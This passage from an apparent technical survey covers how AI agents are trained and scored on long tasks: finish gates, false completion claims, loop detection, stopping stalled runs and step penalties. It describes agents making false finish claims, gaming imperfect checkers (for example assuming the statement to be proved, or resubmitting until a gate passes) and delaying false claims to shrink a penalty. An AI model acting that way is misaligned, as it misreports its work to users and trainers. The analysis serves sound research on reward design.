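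The judge disagreed with the scripts on 18.6% of these runs but wrongly failed only 4.6% of the successful ones. Most of its errors must therefore have been wrong passes, and at least 13% of the runs that the scripts marked as failures earned a reward of 1. Some of these may have been real successes, since Cui and colleagues found that scripts had rejected many valid solutions. The rest were false finishes or other failures that training reinforced.

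Both experiments measured success, but neither reported false finishes or run length. A higher success rate can reduce false finishes without making the agent more honest, because an agent that claims success at the end of every run makes fewer false claims when it completes more tasks.

### Sending the agent back to work

A finish gate checks the work when the agent tries to stop and returns control to the agent if the work fails the check. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) added one to a desktop agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The gate receives the instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages or its finish claim. It can reject a finish up to three times. In one run, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A downloaded file contained all 14, but the calendar contained only eight. The gate found the gap because it read the calendar's stored data.

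The agent completed 29 of 108 long tasks with the gate and 25 without it. The gate sent the agent back on 28 tasks, and the agent succeeded on six of them. The gate still passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Most of these contained wrong values or reasoning errors, which the gate could not detect because it read the same source as the agent and interpreted it the same way. Yang and colleagues judged that a check for basic faults, such as a file in the wrong place, could have caught only 14 of the 68.

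Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested a gate that doesn't make such mistakes. Agents had to find between 10 and 100 distinct items in a code repository, and the gate refused to end the run until the count of valid items reached the target. The table gives the results for three models in two agent programs, with 36 tasks in each condition:

| Model and agent program | Success, no gate | Success, gate | Duplicate submissions, no gate | Duplicate submissions, gate |
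|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini, Native | 3% | 8% | 88% | 87% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, LangGraph | 8% | 3% | 87% | 88% |
| gpt-4.1, Native | 31% | 33% | 56% | 64% |
| gpt-4.1, LangGraph | 31% | 39% | 68% | 75% |
| gpt-5.4, Native | 31% | 47% | 11% | 22% |
| gpt-5.4, LangGraph | 17% | 22% | 66% | 74% |

The gate made it impossible to end a run with a false finish, but most of the agents it blocked still failed. They used up their step budgets instead, often by resubmitting items. In the condition with the largest gain, gpt-5.4 found more valid items overall but fewer per step (0.80 instead of 1.18). Each agent attempted each task only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

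On a second set of tasks, which required small edits and checks, no agent finished any task with or without the gate. Success rates rose to 25–50% when the software also tracked the remaining items and steered the agents towards them. On the repository tasks, similar tracking raised success rates to 69–78% and eliminated duplicates. The agents evidently needed to be told what was left to do, as well as that they had not finished.

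Feedback can supply this information, though it doesn't always help. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, a 2025 paper on verifiers, one web agent went back, sorted the search results correctly and chose the right item after a verifier pointed out its oversight. Another agent got accurate feedback and still could not recover. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a check on individual actions. On one task, the check repeatedly blocked actions that broke the rules, and the agent never found a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts.

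A gate therefore needs a rule for ending the run when the agent keeps failing the check. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes a system for writing formal mathematics that returns feedback after a failed check and lets the agent continue. If the agent gives three replies in a row without using a tool or passing the check, the system ends the run as a failure.

### What an agent can learn from a gate

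Yang et al. and Cai et al. added gates to already trained models, so their results show how a gate affects a run, but not what an agent would learn if it were trained with one throughout. The earlier reward calculation suggests that such an agent could learn to leave the checking to the gate.

In that calculation, with a chance $p$ of 0.6 that the task was complete, an agent under a perfect verifier had an expected reward of 0.64 if it checked the order page first and 0.40 if it claimed success at once. Suppose a gate instead returns rejected claims without the 0.5 penalty. An agent that claims success at once then earns 1 with probability 0.6, and otherwise learns that the task is incomplete and can still stop honestly for 0.1. Its expected reward is 0.64, the same as for checking first, and it saves a step.

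An agent trained like this may stop checking its own work and then make false claims when someone uses it without the gate. A developer can counter this by charging for each rejected claim. If looking costs $k$ and a rejection costs $r$, checking first pays when

$$r > \frac{k}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.6$, the penalty for a rejected finish has to exceed 2.5 times the penalty for looking. At $p = 0.9$, it has to exceed ten times as much, because the agent expects a rejection only one time in ten.

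The problem is worse when every action in a run gets the same advantage, because a rejected false claim then gets the same credit as the other actions if the agent goes on to finish the task.

An imperfect gate is also more likely to pass unfinished work when the agent can submit repeatedly. If the gate passes 10% of unfinished work and its errors are independent, an unfinished task has a 27% chance of passing within three attempts. Errors on the same work are unlikely to be independent, but the agent can change the work after each rejection and may learn from the feedback what to change.

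Yang and colleagues' counts show that this can happen without training. Of the 28 tasks that the gate sent back, 22 ended with imperfect results, and the gate's last verdict was a rejection on at most eight of those. The agent therefore eventually passed the gate on at least 14 tasks without fully completing them. It may have made honest progress on some, but training on the gate's verdict would reward all of them as successes.

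The agent may also find a way to pass the check without finishing the task. In *Math Foundation Formalization Agent*, the checker for proof tasks looks for only one marker of unfinished work, "Admitted". The checker for other tasks also rejects "Axiom" and "Conjecture", which introduce a statement without proving it. An agent with repeated access to the proof-task checker could learn to assume the statement it was supposed to prove. The paper does not report that this happened, and other checks might catch it.

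One safeguard is to base the final reward on checks that the gate doesn't use, so that an agent can't earn it merely by fixing whatever the gate reports. Evaluators should also record the agent's first claim, before any feedback. Because the gate's feedback helps shape the last claim, that claim can look accurate even if the agent's first claim was wrong in every run.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

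*VReAct* (2026), a design for adding verification to agents, points out that a rule-based check passes any result whose errors the rule does not cover. The shop's checker would pass an agent that handled all three orders correctly but also deleted the customer's saved address. The developer could add a check for the address, but the agent might next change the payment card or send a message to the seller.

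Checks can omit even a condition stated in the instruction. One OpenComputer task asks the agent to arrange a piano piece for four instruments and gives the exact pitches for the viola and cello. Wei and colleagues print nine checks for this task, including ones for the number of notes, the dynamics and the exported file. None tests the pitches, so an agent could pass all nine with the wrong notes. They describe the list as representative, so the full set may be stricter.

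Some conditions are easy to state but hard to check in code, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. Wei and colleagues found 17 tasks with at least one such condition and excluded them from the benchmark. The checkers' high agreement with people therefore applies to tasks selected because a program could check them.

A model can write criteria for tasks that have no checker, but it usually derives them from the task instruction. VeriCUA's judge writes at most five criteria and is prompted not to add unrelated or overly strict ones. These limits help it avoid the invented requirements that Rosset and colleagues found in early rubrics, but they may also cause it to omit requirements the user took for granted. Rosset and colleagues' verifier checks separately for side effects the user didn't request, though it can find only those that appear in the run's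 record.

Comparing the whole database before and after the run would reveal the deleted address. It would also list every harmless change, such as a new login time, so someone would have to decide which changes the customer would have minded.

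## Scoring loops and stalled runs

When Cai and colleagues' gate blocked agents from ending unfinished runs, many resubmitted items they had already found until their budgets ran out. An agent in this position should change its approach or stop, and a trainer who wants to reward either choice must first detect that the run has stalled. In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues had experts label repetition by hand, which is too slow for scoring thousands of training runs.

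### A simple loop detector

A loop consists of repeated actions that neither change the state nor bring new information. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, turn this into a test on the record of the run. Each step gets a signature made up of the action and the observation that follows it:

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t),\, o_{t+1})$$

Here $\kappa$ removes differences in formatting, such as extra spaces or the order of arguments. A step counts as looping if its signature matches that of an earlier step. A practical detector can do this after each step:

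1. Compute the signature, leaving out anything that changes by itself, such as a clock or a step counter.
2. Count the matching signatures among the last $w$ steps.
3. Flag the step if there are at least $n$ matches.

In the shop run that ends at a dead button, suppose the agent cancels the lamp at step 8, opens the kettle's page at step 9 and clicks the dead button from step 10 onwards. The first click gives a new signature. The second, at step 11, leaves the same page on the screen, so a detector with $n = 1$ flags it with 19 steps left in the budget.

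Chen, Singh and colleagues use $n = 1$ and search the whole run. They also describe a slower rule in OpenHands, a program for coding agents, which flags an agent when the same action returns the same observation four times in a row. In the shop, that rule would flag the agent at step 13, only two steps later. But it would miss an agent that alternates between the kettle's page and a help page, because that agent never takes the same action twice in a row.

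In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) check for repetition before each action runs. Their software intercepts an action if the agent has already taken it twice in the same observed state. In one household game, an agent kept examining, opening and closing a microwave, and the software stepped in when the agent tried to examine it a third time.

### Where the detector errs

An exact comparison makes mistakes in both directions:

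| What the agent does in the shop | Flagged? | Really a loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks a dead button again | Yes | Yes |
| Reloads a "cancellation pending" page while the shop processes the request | Yes, until the page changes | No |
| Retries after a network error and gets the same error | Yes | No, if the fault may clear |
| Goes back to an unchanged order list to open the next order | Yes | No |
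| Clicks "add one to basket" again and sees the same confirmation | Yes | No, because the basket has changed |
| Rewords the same search of the help pages and learns nothing | No | Yes |

A rule that compares only actions raises even more false alarms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that flags any action repeated within a set number of steps. Chen, Singh and colleagues studied runs by Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a benchmark where agents solve coding problems through tool calls, and found that about 30% of repeated calls returned something new. If the number of steps were set high enough, the formula would flag all of those calls too.

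Comparing observations doesn't reliably distinguish useful polling or retries from a stalled loop, because the screen may look the same until the request succeeds. A developer can give these actions their own limits, such as ten reloads or two minutes, and exempt them from the loop rule until they reach one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a feedback path with no effective limit on turns, time, retries or cost.

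Loops are harder to catch without also flagging useful work when the agent changes the wording each time. Chen, Singh and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, such as calls with slightly different arguments. When the agent could see its full history, these made up 47% of its actions and were more common in solved tasks than in failed ones. An agent that searches row 3 of a grid and then row 4 is making progress, even though the two calls look alike. In a conversation, similar wording is a better sign of a loop. For example, one agent in a puzzle game asked whether a man had an identical twin who was executed, then asked whether the execution involved his look-alike twin.

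A run with a correctly detected loop can still succeed. On CodeGym, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its runs with a loop and 12% of those without one, so scoring every looping run as a failure would be wrong about half the time. The comparison doesn't show that loops cause failure, since hard tasks may produce both.

Some loops come from missing information. When the software summarised older steps to save space, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. In a separate test, deleting the record of the latest tool call raised the chance that the agent would repeat that call from 3.3% to 48.8%. A penalty for such a repeat punishes the agent for not using a record it could no longer read.

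### Blame for the steps before a loop

Every action in a run shares one advantage, so cancelling the lamp gets the same blame as the 21 useless clicks on the dead button. Cancelling the lamp gets positive credit in other runs that succeed, so the blame can average out over many groups. But the blame still adds noise, and a long loop adds many steps from which the agent learns little.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, argue that loops can also bias the credit when the trainer uses a critic, a second network that estimates the reward still to come. With estimates $V_t$ and rewards $r_t$, the advantage of a step is

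$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^j \delta_{t+j}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

The settings $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reduce the weight of later steps. If both are 1, a step's advantage is the sum of all changes in the critic's estimate from that step on, plus any reward. Suppose the critic estimates the shop run's chance of success at 0.3 before the lamp's cancellation and 0.5 after it, and the estimate then falls to 0 during the useless clicks. The cancellation raised the estimate by 0.2, but its advantage is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. If the sum stops where the loop begins, the advantage is +0.2.

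This correction depends on the trainer keeping the estimate of 0.5 at the cut, which preserves the credit for the lamp. If the trainer records a final reward of 0 there instead, the advantage returns to −0.3.

Zou and colleagues also give a condition under which the expected advantage of an early step must be negative. Let the step come $\Delta$ steps before the agent gets stuck, and let the useless tail last $L$ steps. If the critic's estimate falls by at least $v$ per step in the tail, and $\gamma\lambda$ is close to 1, the condition is

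$$v > \frac{\Delta}{L}$$

A longer tail makes the condition easier to meet, but the critic's estimate must still fall by a total, $vL$, of more than $\Delta$, which is at least 1. If the critic estimates the chance of success, its estimate can't fall by more than 1 in total, so it can't meet the condition. An accurate critic would also expect the loop when it begins, so its estimate would not keep falling on average. The theory therefore gives more support to the claim that loops can lower the credit for early steps than to the claim that they reverse its sign. On failed runs in two tasks, Zou and colleagues found that the advantages of early steps drifted downwards, and that cutting the runs reduced the drift.

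### Ending a training run when progress stops

Zou and colleagues' method, T3, ends a training run when the agent's picture of the task has stopped improving. They tested it on puzzles in which the agent has to gather information. Let $H_t$ be the set of answers that are still possible after step $t$, and let $d$ measure how much the set shrinks in one step. T3 cuts the run when

$$d(H_\tau, H_{\tau+1}) \le \Delta_{\min}$$

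for $k$ steps in a row. The theory behind this assumes that an agent whose beliefs are far from the truth makes larger errors when it updates them. Beyond some point, these errors cancel out what it learns from each new observation, and its expected progress drops to zero or below. Nobody can observe that point directly, so T3 uses a substitute for each task:

- When guessing a hidden number, the run ends at the first guess that contradicts earlier feedback.
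- When identifying a hidden circuit, it ends after three turns that rule out no candidates.
- In a story puzzle with yes-or-no questions, it ends after five consecutive answers of "unknown".
- When estimating a user's taste in films, it ends after the estimate has moved away from the truth twice in a row.

The last rule needs the correct answer during training. The shop has no list of candidate answers, so a trainer would need a different measure there, such as the number of orders in the right state.

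The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with and without T3. PPO uses a critic, while GRPO and GSPO compare runs within a group.

| Task | PPO | PPO with T3 | GRPO | GRPO with T3 | GSPO | GSPO with T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden circuit | 61.7 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 81.0 |
| Hidden number | 91.6 | 94.0 | 61.3 | 91.4 | 96.1 | 99.7 |
| Film preferences | 42.0 | 49.0 | 51.7 | 52.3 | 59.0 | 62.0 |
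| Film recommendation | 24.3 | 38.0 | 12.0 | 32.7 | 14.7 | 55.7 |

T3 also saved tokens. On the circuit task with PPO, training with T3 reached a reward of 0.65 using 66.4% of the tokens that ordinary training needed. On the number task with GSPO, it reached 0.96 using 76.3% of the tokens.

The largest gains came with GRPO and GSPO, which the theory about critics does not cover. Under these methods, every step before the cut still gets the same advantage, calculated for the whole run. Part of the benefit may come from shorter runs, or from an incentive to avoid the moves that end a run.

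A test with random cuts supports the first explanation. On the circuit task, ending runs with a 10% chance at each step raised accuracy from 61.7% to 69.0%, nearly half of T3's gain. But accuracy fell to 57.5% with a 20% chance and to 13.2% with a 50% chance. Waiting longer before a cut lowers the risk of interrupting a run that is still making progress. On the circuit task, accuracy was 79.3% when runs were cut after four stalled turns, compared with 69.2% after two.

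### When training itself becomes repetitive

Without T3, rewards often rose during training and then collapsed. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier described such a collapse in small models trained on simple games. In a game of choosing between uncertain payoffs, the agent reasoned about its options in varied ways early in training, but later repeated nearly the same phrases every time. *RAGEN* calls this the "Echo Trap".

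An agent's reasoning can collapse into repetition across many runs. A loop detector could miss this, because no single run has to repeat an action. A better warning sign is a drop in the spread of rewards across several attempts at the same task. For an agent trained with PPO on one game, the spread dropped sharply at training step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90.

Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on the tasks where rewards varied most. In the same game, keeping the top 75% of tasks extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top half prevented the collapse. The follow-up, *RAGEN-2* (2026), is also about reasoning collapse in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

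### Letting the agent quit, or stopping it from outside

Outside training, a stalled run can end because the agent gives up or because other software stops it. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*. To let the agent give up, they added a prompt instruction that allowed it to exit. To stop the agent externally, they used a separate call to the same model, which checked the run after every step and answered yes or no on whether to stop.

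They counted redundant steps as those after the last new sub-goal. If an agent reached its third of four sub-goals at step 20 and failed at step 40, it had 20 redundant steps. A fully successful run had none. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B in three simulated environments:

| Environment | Exit method | Success | Average progress | Redundant steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
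| ALFWorld (household tasks) | None | 76.1% | 81.1% | 2.3 | 19.0 |
| | Instruction | 61.2% | 67.4% | 1.4 | 13.8 |
| | Checker | 70.2% | 79.3% | 1.4 | 13.4 |
| BabyAI (grid navigation) | None | 49.1% | 62.8% | 8.8 | 26.4 |
| | Instruction | 36.6% | 53.1% | 7.4 | 18.2 |
| | Checker | 42.0% | 59.3% | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | None | 34.4% | 67.5% | 15.7 | 31.4 |
| | Instruction | 18.9% | 59.8% | 8.3 | 21.2 |
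| | Checker | 27.8% | 63.6% | 6.0 | 17.4 |

The checker did better than the instruction in all three environments, but it still reduced the success rate by 6 to 7 percentage points. Lu, Ding and colleagues call the losses minor, which describes the loss in progress better than the loss in success. In ScienceWorld, the checker reduced the agent's successes by about a fifth.

Only some of the steps that the checker saved were redundant. In ScienceWorld, 9.7 of the 14 steps saved per run were redundant, but in ALFWorld only 0.9 of 5.6 were. An agent that explores for ten steps before reaching its next sub-goal is doing useful work, but a checker may not detect this at the time.

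The study's measure of lost progress counts only the tasks where progress fell. For the checker in ALFWorld, the average loss was 8.7 points, but average progress fell by only 1.8 points. Some of the measured loss is therefore probably ordinary variation between runs.

The checker was much less reliable with a weaker model. With Llama 3.1 8B in BabyAI, it cut the average run from 27.1 steps to 6.6, but success fell from 41.1% to 16.1%. When runs ended early only if the checker and the agent both agreed, success rose to 46.4%, but runs averaged 25.1 steps, only 2 fewer than without the checker.

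A run stopped from outside also has no finish claim, so the user may not know what the agent completed, and the trainer has no honest stop to reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent unable to finish report what it accomplished, what blocked it and what might help. The software could give the agent one last turn to write this report after the checker triggers a stop.

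### Limiting how often good runs get stopped

A checker that runs after every step has many chances to stop a good run by mistake. If each check wrongly stops 5% of good runs and the errors are independent, 20 checks will stop 64% of them. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that limits the chance of wrongly stopping a good run over its whole length. It works with any verifier that scores the run after each step.

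The developer first collects runs with known outcomes. One part of this set trains a simple classifier for each step, which uses the scores so far to estimate the chance $g_t$ that the run will succeed. If a share $\pi$ of the runs succeeded, the evidence against a new run is

$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

$M_t$ estimates how much more likely the scores are in a failing run than in a successful one. Suppose 60% of runs succeed, but the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success. Then $M_t$ is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6, so these scores are about six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

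The other part of the set fixes the threshold. For each successful run in it, the developer records the highest value that $M_t$ reached at any step. The threshold is high enough that, with an allowance for chance, at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs should ever cross it. The software stops a new run as soon as $M_t$ does. The guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{share of successful runs stopped} \le \alpha) \ge 1-\delta$$

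where the probability refers to the choice of runs for setting the threshold. Because the method uses the highest value from each run, the limit applies to all the checks together.

The guarantee requires at least $\log\delta / \log(1-\alpha)$ successful runs in the second part, which is 29 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With fewer, the method never stops any run. New runs must also resemble the ones in the set. Training changes the agent, so a threshold chosen before training loses its guarantee. The limit is an average over all tasks, so the method could still stop most successful runs on an unusual task where good runs start slowly.

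The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failing runs the method will catch. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, with a limit of 40% on wrongly stopped runs, the method stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. The verifier's raw scores stopped 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones.

On a set of mathematics problems, *E-valuator* cut token use by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, a loss of one correct answer in seven. Skipping one problem in seven at random would lose about as many correct answers and save about 14% of the tokens, so the method did little better than chance at this setting. In its best reported result, it cut token use by 20% and kept up to 90% of the original accuracy.

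### What a penalty on repetition teaches

A trainer can also deduct reward for each repeated step. In the shop, suppose an honest stop earns 0.1 and the agent has just hit a server error on the kettle's page. If a retry works one time in five, it adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18 to the expected reward, so a repetition penalty above 0.18 makes giving up the better choice. At the dead button a retry never works, so even a tiny penalty makes stopping better. A small penalty could in principle remove hopeless repeats and keep useful retries, but the agent has to learn to tell them apart.

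Chen, Singh and colleagues tested a penalty on every looping step. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 15.0%, and the average run shortened from 15.0 steps to 6.4. The success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 24.7%. They then placed both the untrained and the penalised agent at 250 points where a loop had occurred. The untrained agent chose to finish in 3.6% of cases and the penalised agent in 26.0%. In about a fifth of cases, each agent chose the action that had originally broken the loop. The penalty had mostly taught the agent to finish when stuck. Finishing in CodeGym means submitting an answer, so an agent that escapes a loop this way without having solved the problem produces a false finish.

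DeLoop trains the agent to prefer the first later action that broke the loop over the repeated one. It reduced the share of runs with a loop to 6.1%, with a success rate of 25.9%. In two larger models, the success rate rose by about 7 percentage points, so avoiding loops can leave more room for useful work.

DeLoop also suppressed some reasonable retries. When retrying a call made sense because an earlier call had returned a different result, the untrained agent retried in 51.7% of samples and the trained agent in 36.1%. At looping points, the rate fell from 16.5% to 8.3%. Training therefore cut retries by about half at looping points and by about 30% where they were reasonable.

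With a higher learning rate, DeLoop made the agent quit almost at once. Only 0.7% of runs still had loops, but runs averaged 1.6 steps and success fell to 19.3%. Judged by loop rate alone, this version would look like one of the best. A repetition penalty can also encourage the agent to quit early on hard tasks. If every run in a group fails, the run that gave up first may have the fewest repeats and so the highest reward. GRPO's scaling would then turn that slight difference in reward into a strong push towards giving up.

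A detected loop can instead trigger help from another model. Yu and colleagues paired Jev, a fast model that chooses actions without writing out any reasoning, with a slower language model that took over for two steps when Jev began to repeat itself. On a set of navigation tasks, Jev succeeded 39% of the time alone, 62% when the software replaced each repeated action with Jev's next choice, and 97% to 100% with help from a slower model, depending on the model. In a separate comparison, Jev succeeded 99% of the time when loops triggered the help and 74% when about the same amount of help came at random times.

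Helping an agent only after it starts looping is too late if it has already made a mistake that it can't undo. In a cooking game, GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it chose every action. When it took over only after Jev repeated itself, the pair lost 17 games, all because Jev had already taken an irreversible action, such as ruining an ingredient.

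## Scoring steps taken after the task is complete

After cancelling both orders, the shop agent keeps reopening the order page, and a loop detector would flag most of those steps. But the detector can't identify when the task is complete, so it would miss an agent that cancels both orders and then does something new, such as buying another lamp. A trainer has to know when the task was completed to score the steps that follow.

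### Finding the moment of completion

Let $G(s)$ be 1 when a state satisfies every condition of the task, and let $s_t$ be the state after step $t$. The task is first complete at step

$$t^* = \min\{t : G(s_t) = 1\}$$

Suppose that in the shop example's correct finish, the second cancellation goes through at step 13, so $t^* = 13$ and only the finish action follows. The run that stalls cancels both orders by step 15 and then takes fifteen more steps. A checker that reads only the final state can't distinguish these two runs. It also can't distinguish an agent that never cancelled the kettle order from one that cancelled it and then reinstated it. The software therefore has to test the state after every action, or save copies of the states and test them later.

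For the shop, that means a short database query per step, but a model acting as the judge would need up to 30 calls per run. A binary search, which tests the middle state and then the middle of whichever half contains the change, needs only about five calls, but it works only if a completed task stays complete.

As with the checks that stop stalled runs, errors add up over repeated tests. If a checker wrongly passes 2% of unfinished states and its errors are independent, it has a 45% chance of marking the task complete too early at least once over 30 such states. Requiring two passes in a row would reduce this to about 1%, but a checker that misreads one screen will probably misread the next one too, because the two are nearly identical.

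A task can look finished just before it is complete. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), which tests whether agents could operate desktop software for blind users, describes an agent that had to save a Word file as a PDF. The agent opened the export option and selected PDF but never clicked the final Save button. A judge that recognised the right menu path could wrongly mark the task as complete.

Some tasks end in an answer and change nothing in the environment. For these, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) says an agent has missed its termination if it continues to reason or call tools after producing its final answer. This rule counts extra steps only from the final answer, which may come long after the agent had the facts it needed.

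A developer could also have the software end each training run at $t^*$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that ending a run at a terminal state saves steps but requires a reliable detector. The agent would also get no practice in recognising when a task is complete, because the software would decide when to stop.

### Checking, wandering and doing damage

Steps after $t^*$ can help, waste time or do harm:

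| What the shop agent does after cancelling both orders | Kind of step | What a scorer needs to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the kettle's page once to read its status | Useful verification | A record of what the agent had already seen |
| Reopens the same page ten times | Harmless wandering | A comparison with earlier observations |
| Reinstates the kettle order | Undoes the result | A test of the state after each step |
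| Buys another lamp | Side effect | A comparison of the wider state with the state at $t^*$ |

Even the useful check looks redundant to the scorer, which has information the agent lacked: the kettle order was already cancelled. If the cancellation had failed, the same check would have come before $t^*$ and led to a repair. A rule that penalises every step after $t^*$ therefore penalises checking only in runs where the work was already right.

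Chen and colleagues found in their household benchmark that wandering is common in some models. It can also do damage. In an Excel task from *Are We There Yet?*, an agent created the new sheet it was asked for, then kept pressing the new-sheet button and adding more. A checker that tested only whether a new sheet existed would pass this run. Failures to recognise when to stop accounted for 19.1% of the partly completed attempts in that study, but the figure also includes agents that stopped too early.

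A penalty can avoid discouraging useful checks by targeting steps that neither inspect nor change anything. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) penalises an agent for running the same command a third time in a row, and for running commands that only wait, do nothing or print fixed text. These rules don't penalise a command that reads a file to confirm an edit. The scheme never adds reward for a step, so an agent can't increase its reward by adding steps that the rules allow.

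### SEAgent's cut at the first redundant step

Successful runs often contain bad steps, which share the credit for the success. *SCOPE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that in labelled runs on a shopping benchmark, 29.8% of the steps in successful runs were wrong and 42.4% of the steps in failed runs were correct.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, use a judge to decide which steps get credit. The judge, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, reads the screenshots of the whole run. It describes each one, reasons about the run and fills in a form that includes whether the task succeeded, which steps were redundant and where the first error occurred. Its prompt defines redundant steps as unnecessary or repeated actions that do not contribute to the goal. The form then determines the labels:

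- If the run succeeded without redundant steps, every action is positive.
- If it succeeded but redundant steps begin at step $k$, only the actions before $k$ are positive.
- If it failed with a first error at step $e$, the actions before $e$ are positive and action $e$ is a failure.

For each positive step, the trainer samples eight actions from the agent in the same situation and rewards those that resemble the labelled action. For each failure, it trains the agent to avoid the action. The paper's main text also counts actions that lead to redundant loops as failures, but the detailed rule leaves steps from $k$ onwards unlabelled, which effectively masks them.

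In the stalled shop run, the agent would get credit for the cancellations but not for reopening the page. It would not learn that it should have finished at step 16, because the run contains no finish action. Even a finish action at step 25 would get no label, because it would come after $k$. The agent learns to finish mainly from clean successful runs, where a matching finish action earns a fixed reward.

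The rule does not refer to $t^*$, so a detour early in the run can remove credit from later steps that do the task. If the agent opens an irrelevant help page at step 3 and the judge marks that step as redundant, both cancellations lose their positive labels. A false finish gets a failure label only if the judge identifies it as the first error, and gets no label if the judge picks an earlier mistake.

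Sun and colleagues measured how well the judge recognises success, but not how well it finds redundant steps. On professional and office software, 69.3% of the runs it judged successful had succeeded, and 82.0% of those it judged unsuccessful had failed. About three in ten of the runs it judged successful were failures, and a false finish in one of those could get a positive label. They trained the judge on 860 runs annotated by GPT-4o. They kept an annotation if its verdict on success matched the benchmark's, whether or not it listed the right steps as redundant.

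Their ablations show that the judge's quality matters. The untrained agent completed 13.0% of tasks in the code editor VS Code. Training on the judge's positive labels raised this to 34.8%, and adding the penalty for failures raised it to 37.7%. With labels from a general-purpose model ten times the judge's size, the agent reached only 11.6%. Raising the penalty to four times the chosen weight lowered success to 23.1%.

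Across five applications, agents trained with the step labels reached 32.2%, compared with 21.8% for two older methods that used the same judge only to judge the whole run. Those methods also used a different learning algorithm, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. None of the ablations removed the cut at step $k$, and Sun and colleagues report no effect on run length. The experiments therefore support step-level labels in general but don't show that the cut taught the agent to stop sooner.

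### The price of another step

A simpler way to discourage unnecessary steps is to penalize every step, without deciding which ones were useful. With the per-step penalty $k$ from the earlier calculation, a run of $T$ steps earns $R - kT$. A discount instead multiplies the reward by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for each step, so the run earns $\gamma^T R$.

Suppose the agent has a 0.7 chance of having completed the task, and ten more steps of checking and repair would raise that to 0.9. Under a perfect verifier that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and counting only the steps still to come, the choices are worth:

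| Efficiency term | Finish now | Check and repair for ten steps | Wander for ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Cost of 0.01 per step | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Cost of 0.03 per step | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Discount of 0.98 per step | 0.70 | 0.735 | 0.572 |
| Discount of 0.97 per step | 0.70 | 0.664 | 0.516 |

All four terms make wandering score lower than finishing. Under the milder ones, an agent that maximises reward still takes the ten steps of checking, but under the harsher ones it skips them along with the wandering. Checking increases expected reward only if the penalty is below 0.02 per step or the discount factor is above about 0.975. At a discount factor of 0.97, the agent stops with a 30% chance of a false finish when checking could have reduced that to 10%.

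An unreliable verifier narrows the range of safe discounts. With the false rejection rate of 0.1 and false acceptance rate of 0.2 from the earlier calculation, a claim is worth 0.69 now and 0.83 after the ten steps, before discounting. A discount of 0.98 reduces the later value to 0.68, so even the milder discount makes it more rewarding to skip the checks.

Discounting is less likely to discourage short checks. Suppose the agent is 95% sure the task is complete, one step would show whether it is, and two more would repair any fault. With a perfect verifier and a discount of 0.97 per step, checking first has an expected value of 0.967, compared with 0.95 for finishing at once.

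A penalty per step makes a long failure score worse than a short one, which encourages an agent with poor prospects to give up. A discount doesn't have this effect when failure earns a reward of 0, because discounting 0 leaves it unchanged. But if a false claim of completion carries a penalty and the trainer discounts that too, the agent gains by delaying the claim. With a discount factor of 0.98 per step, a penalty of 0.5 shrinks to 0.27 after 30 steps. A trainer can avoid this by discounting only successful runs.

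### Effects on run length and success

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), an agent that searches the web and writes research reports, learned with a discount of this kind. In a correct run of $T$ steps with outcome reward $r$, step $i$ earns

$$r \times \gamma^{T-i}$$

The last action always earns the full reward, and earlier actions earn less the longer the run continues after them. If the shop agent finishes at step 16, that step earns 1. If it reopens the order page at step 16 and finishes at step 30, step 16 earns 0.75 at a discount of 0.98. Part of the incentive to finish sooner therefore applies to the decision to stop.

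Moonshot AI says that the discount encourages shorter exploration but does not compare results with and without it. In a separate early test, a version of the agent that could discard unneeded documents took 30% more rounds and performed better, so longer runs can be worthwhile.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileRL*, did test their efficiency term, on an agent that operates Android phones. They compare each successful run with the shortest successful run on the same task. If that run took $T_{\min}$ steps, a successful run of $T_i$ steps earns

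$$R_i = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{T_i - T_{\min}}{T_i}$$

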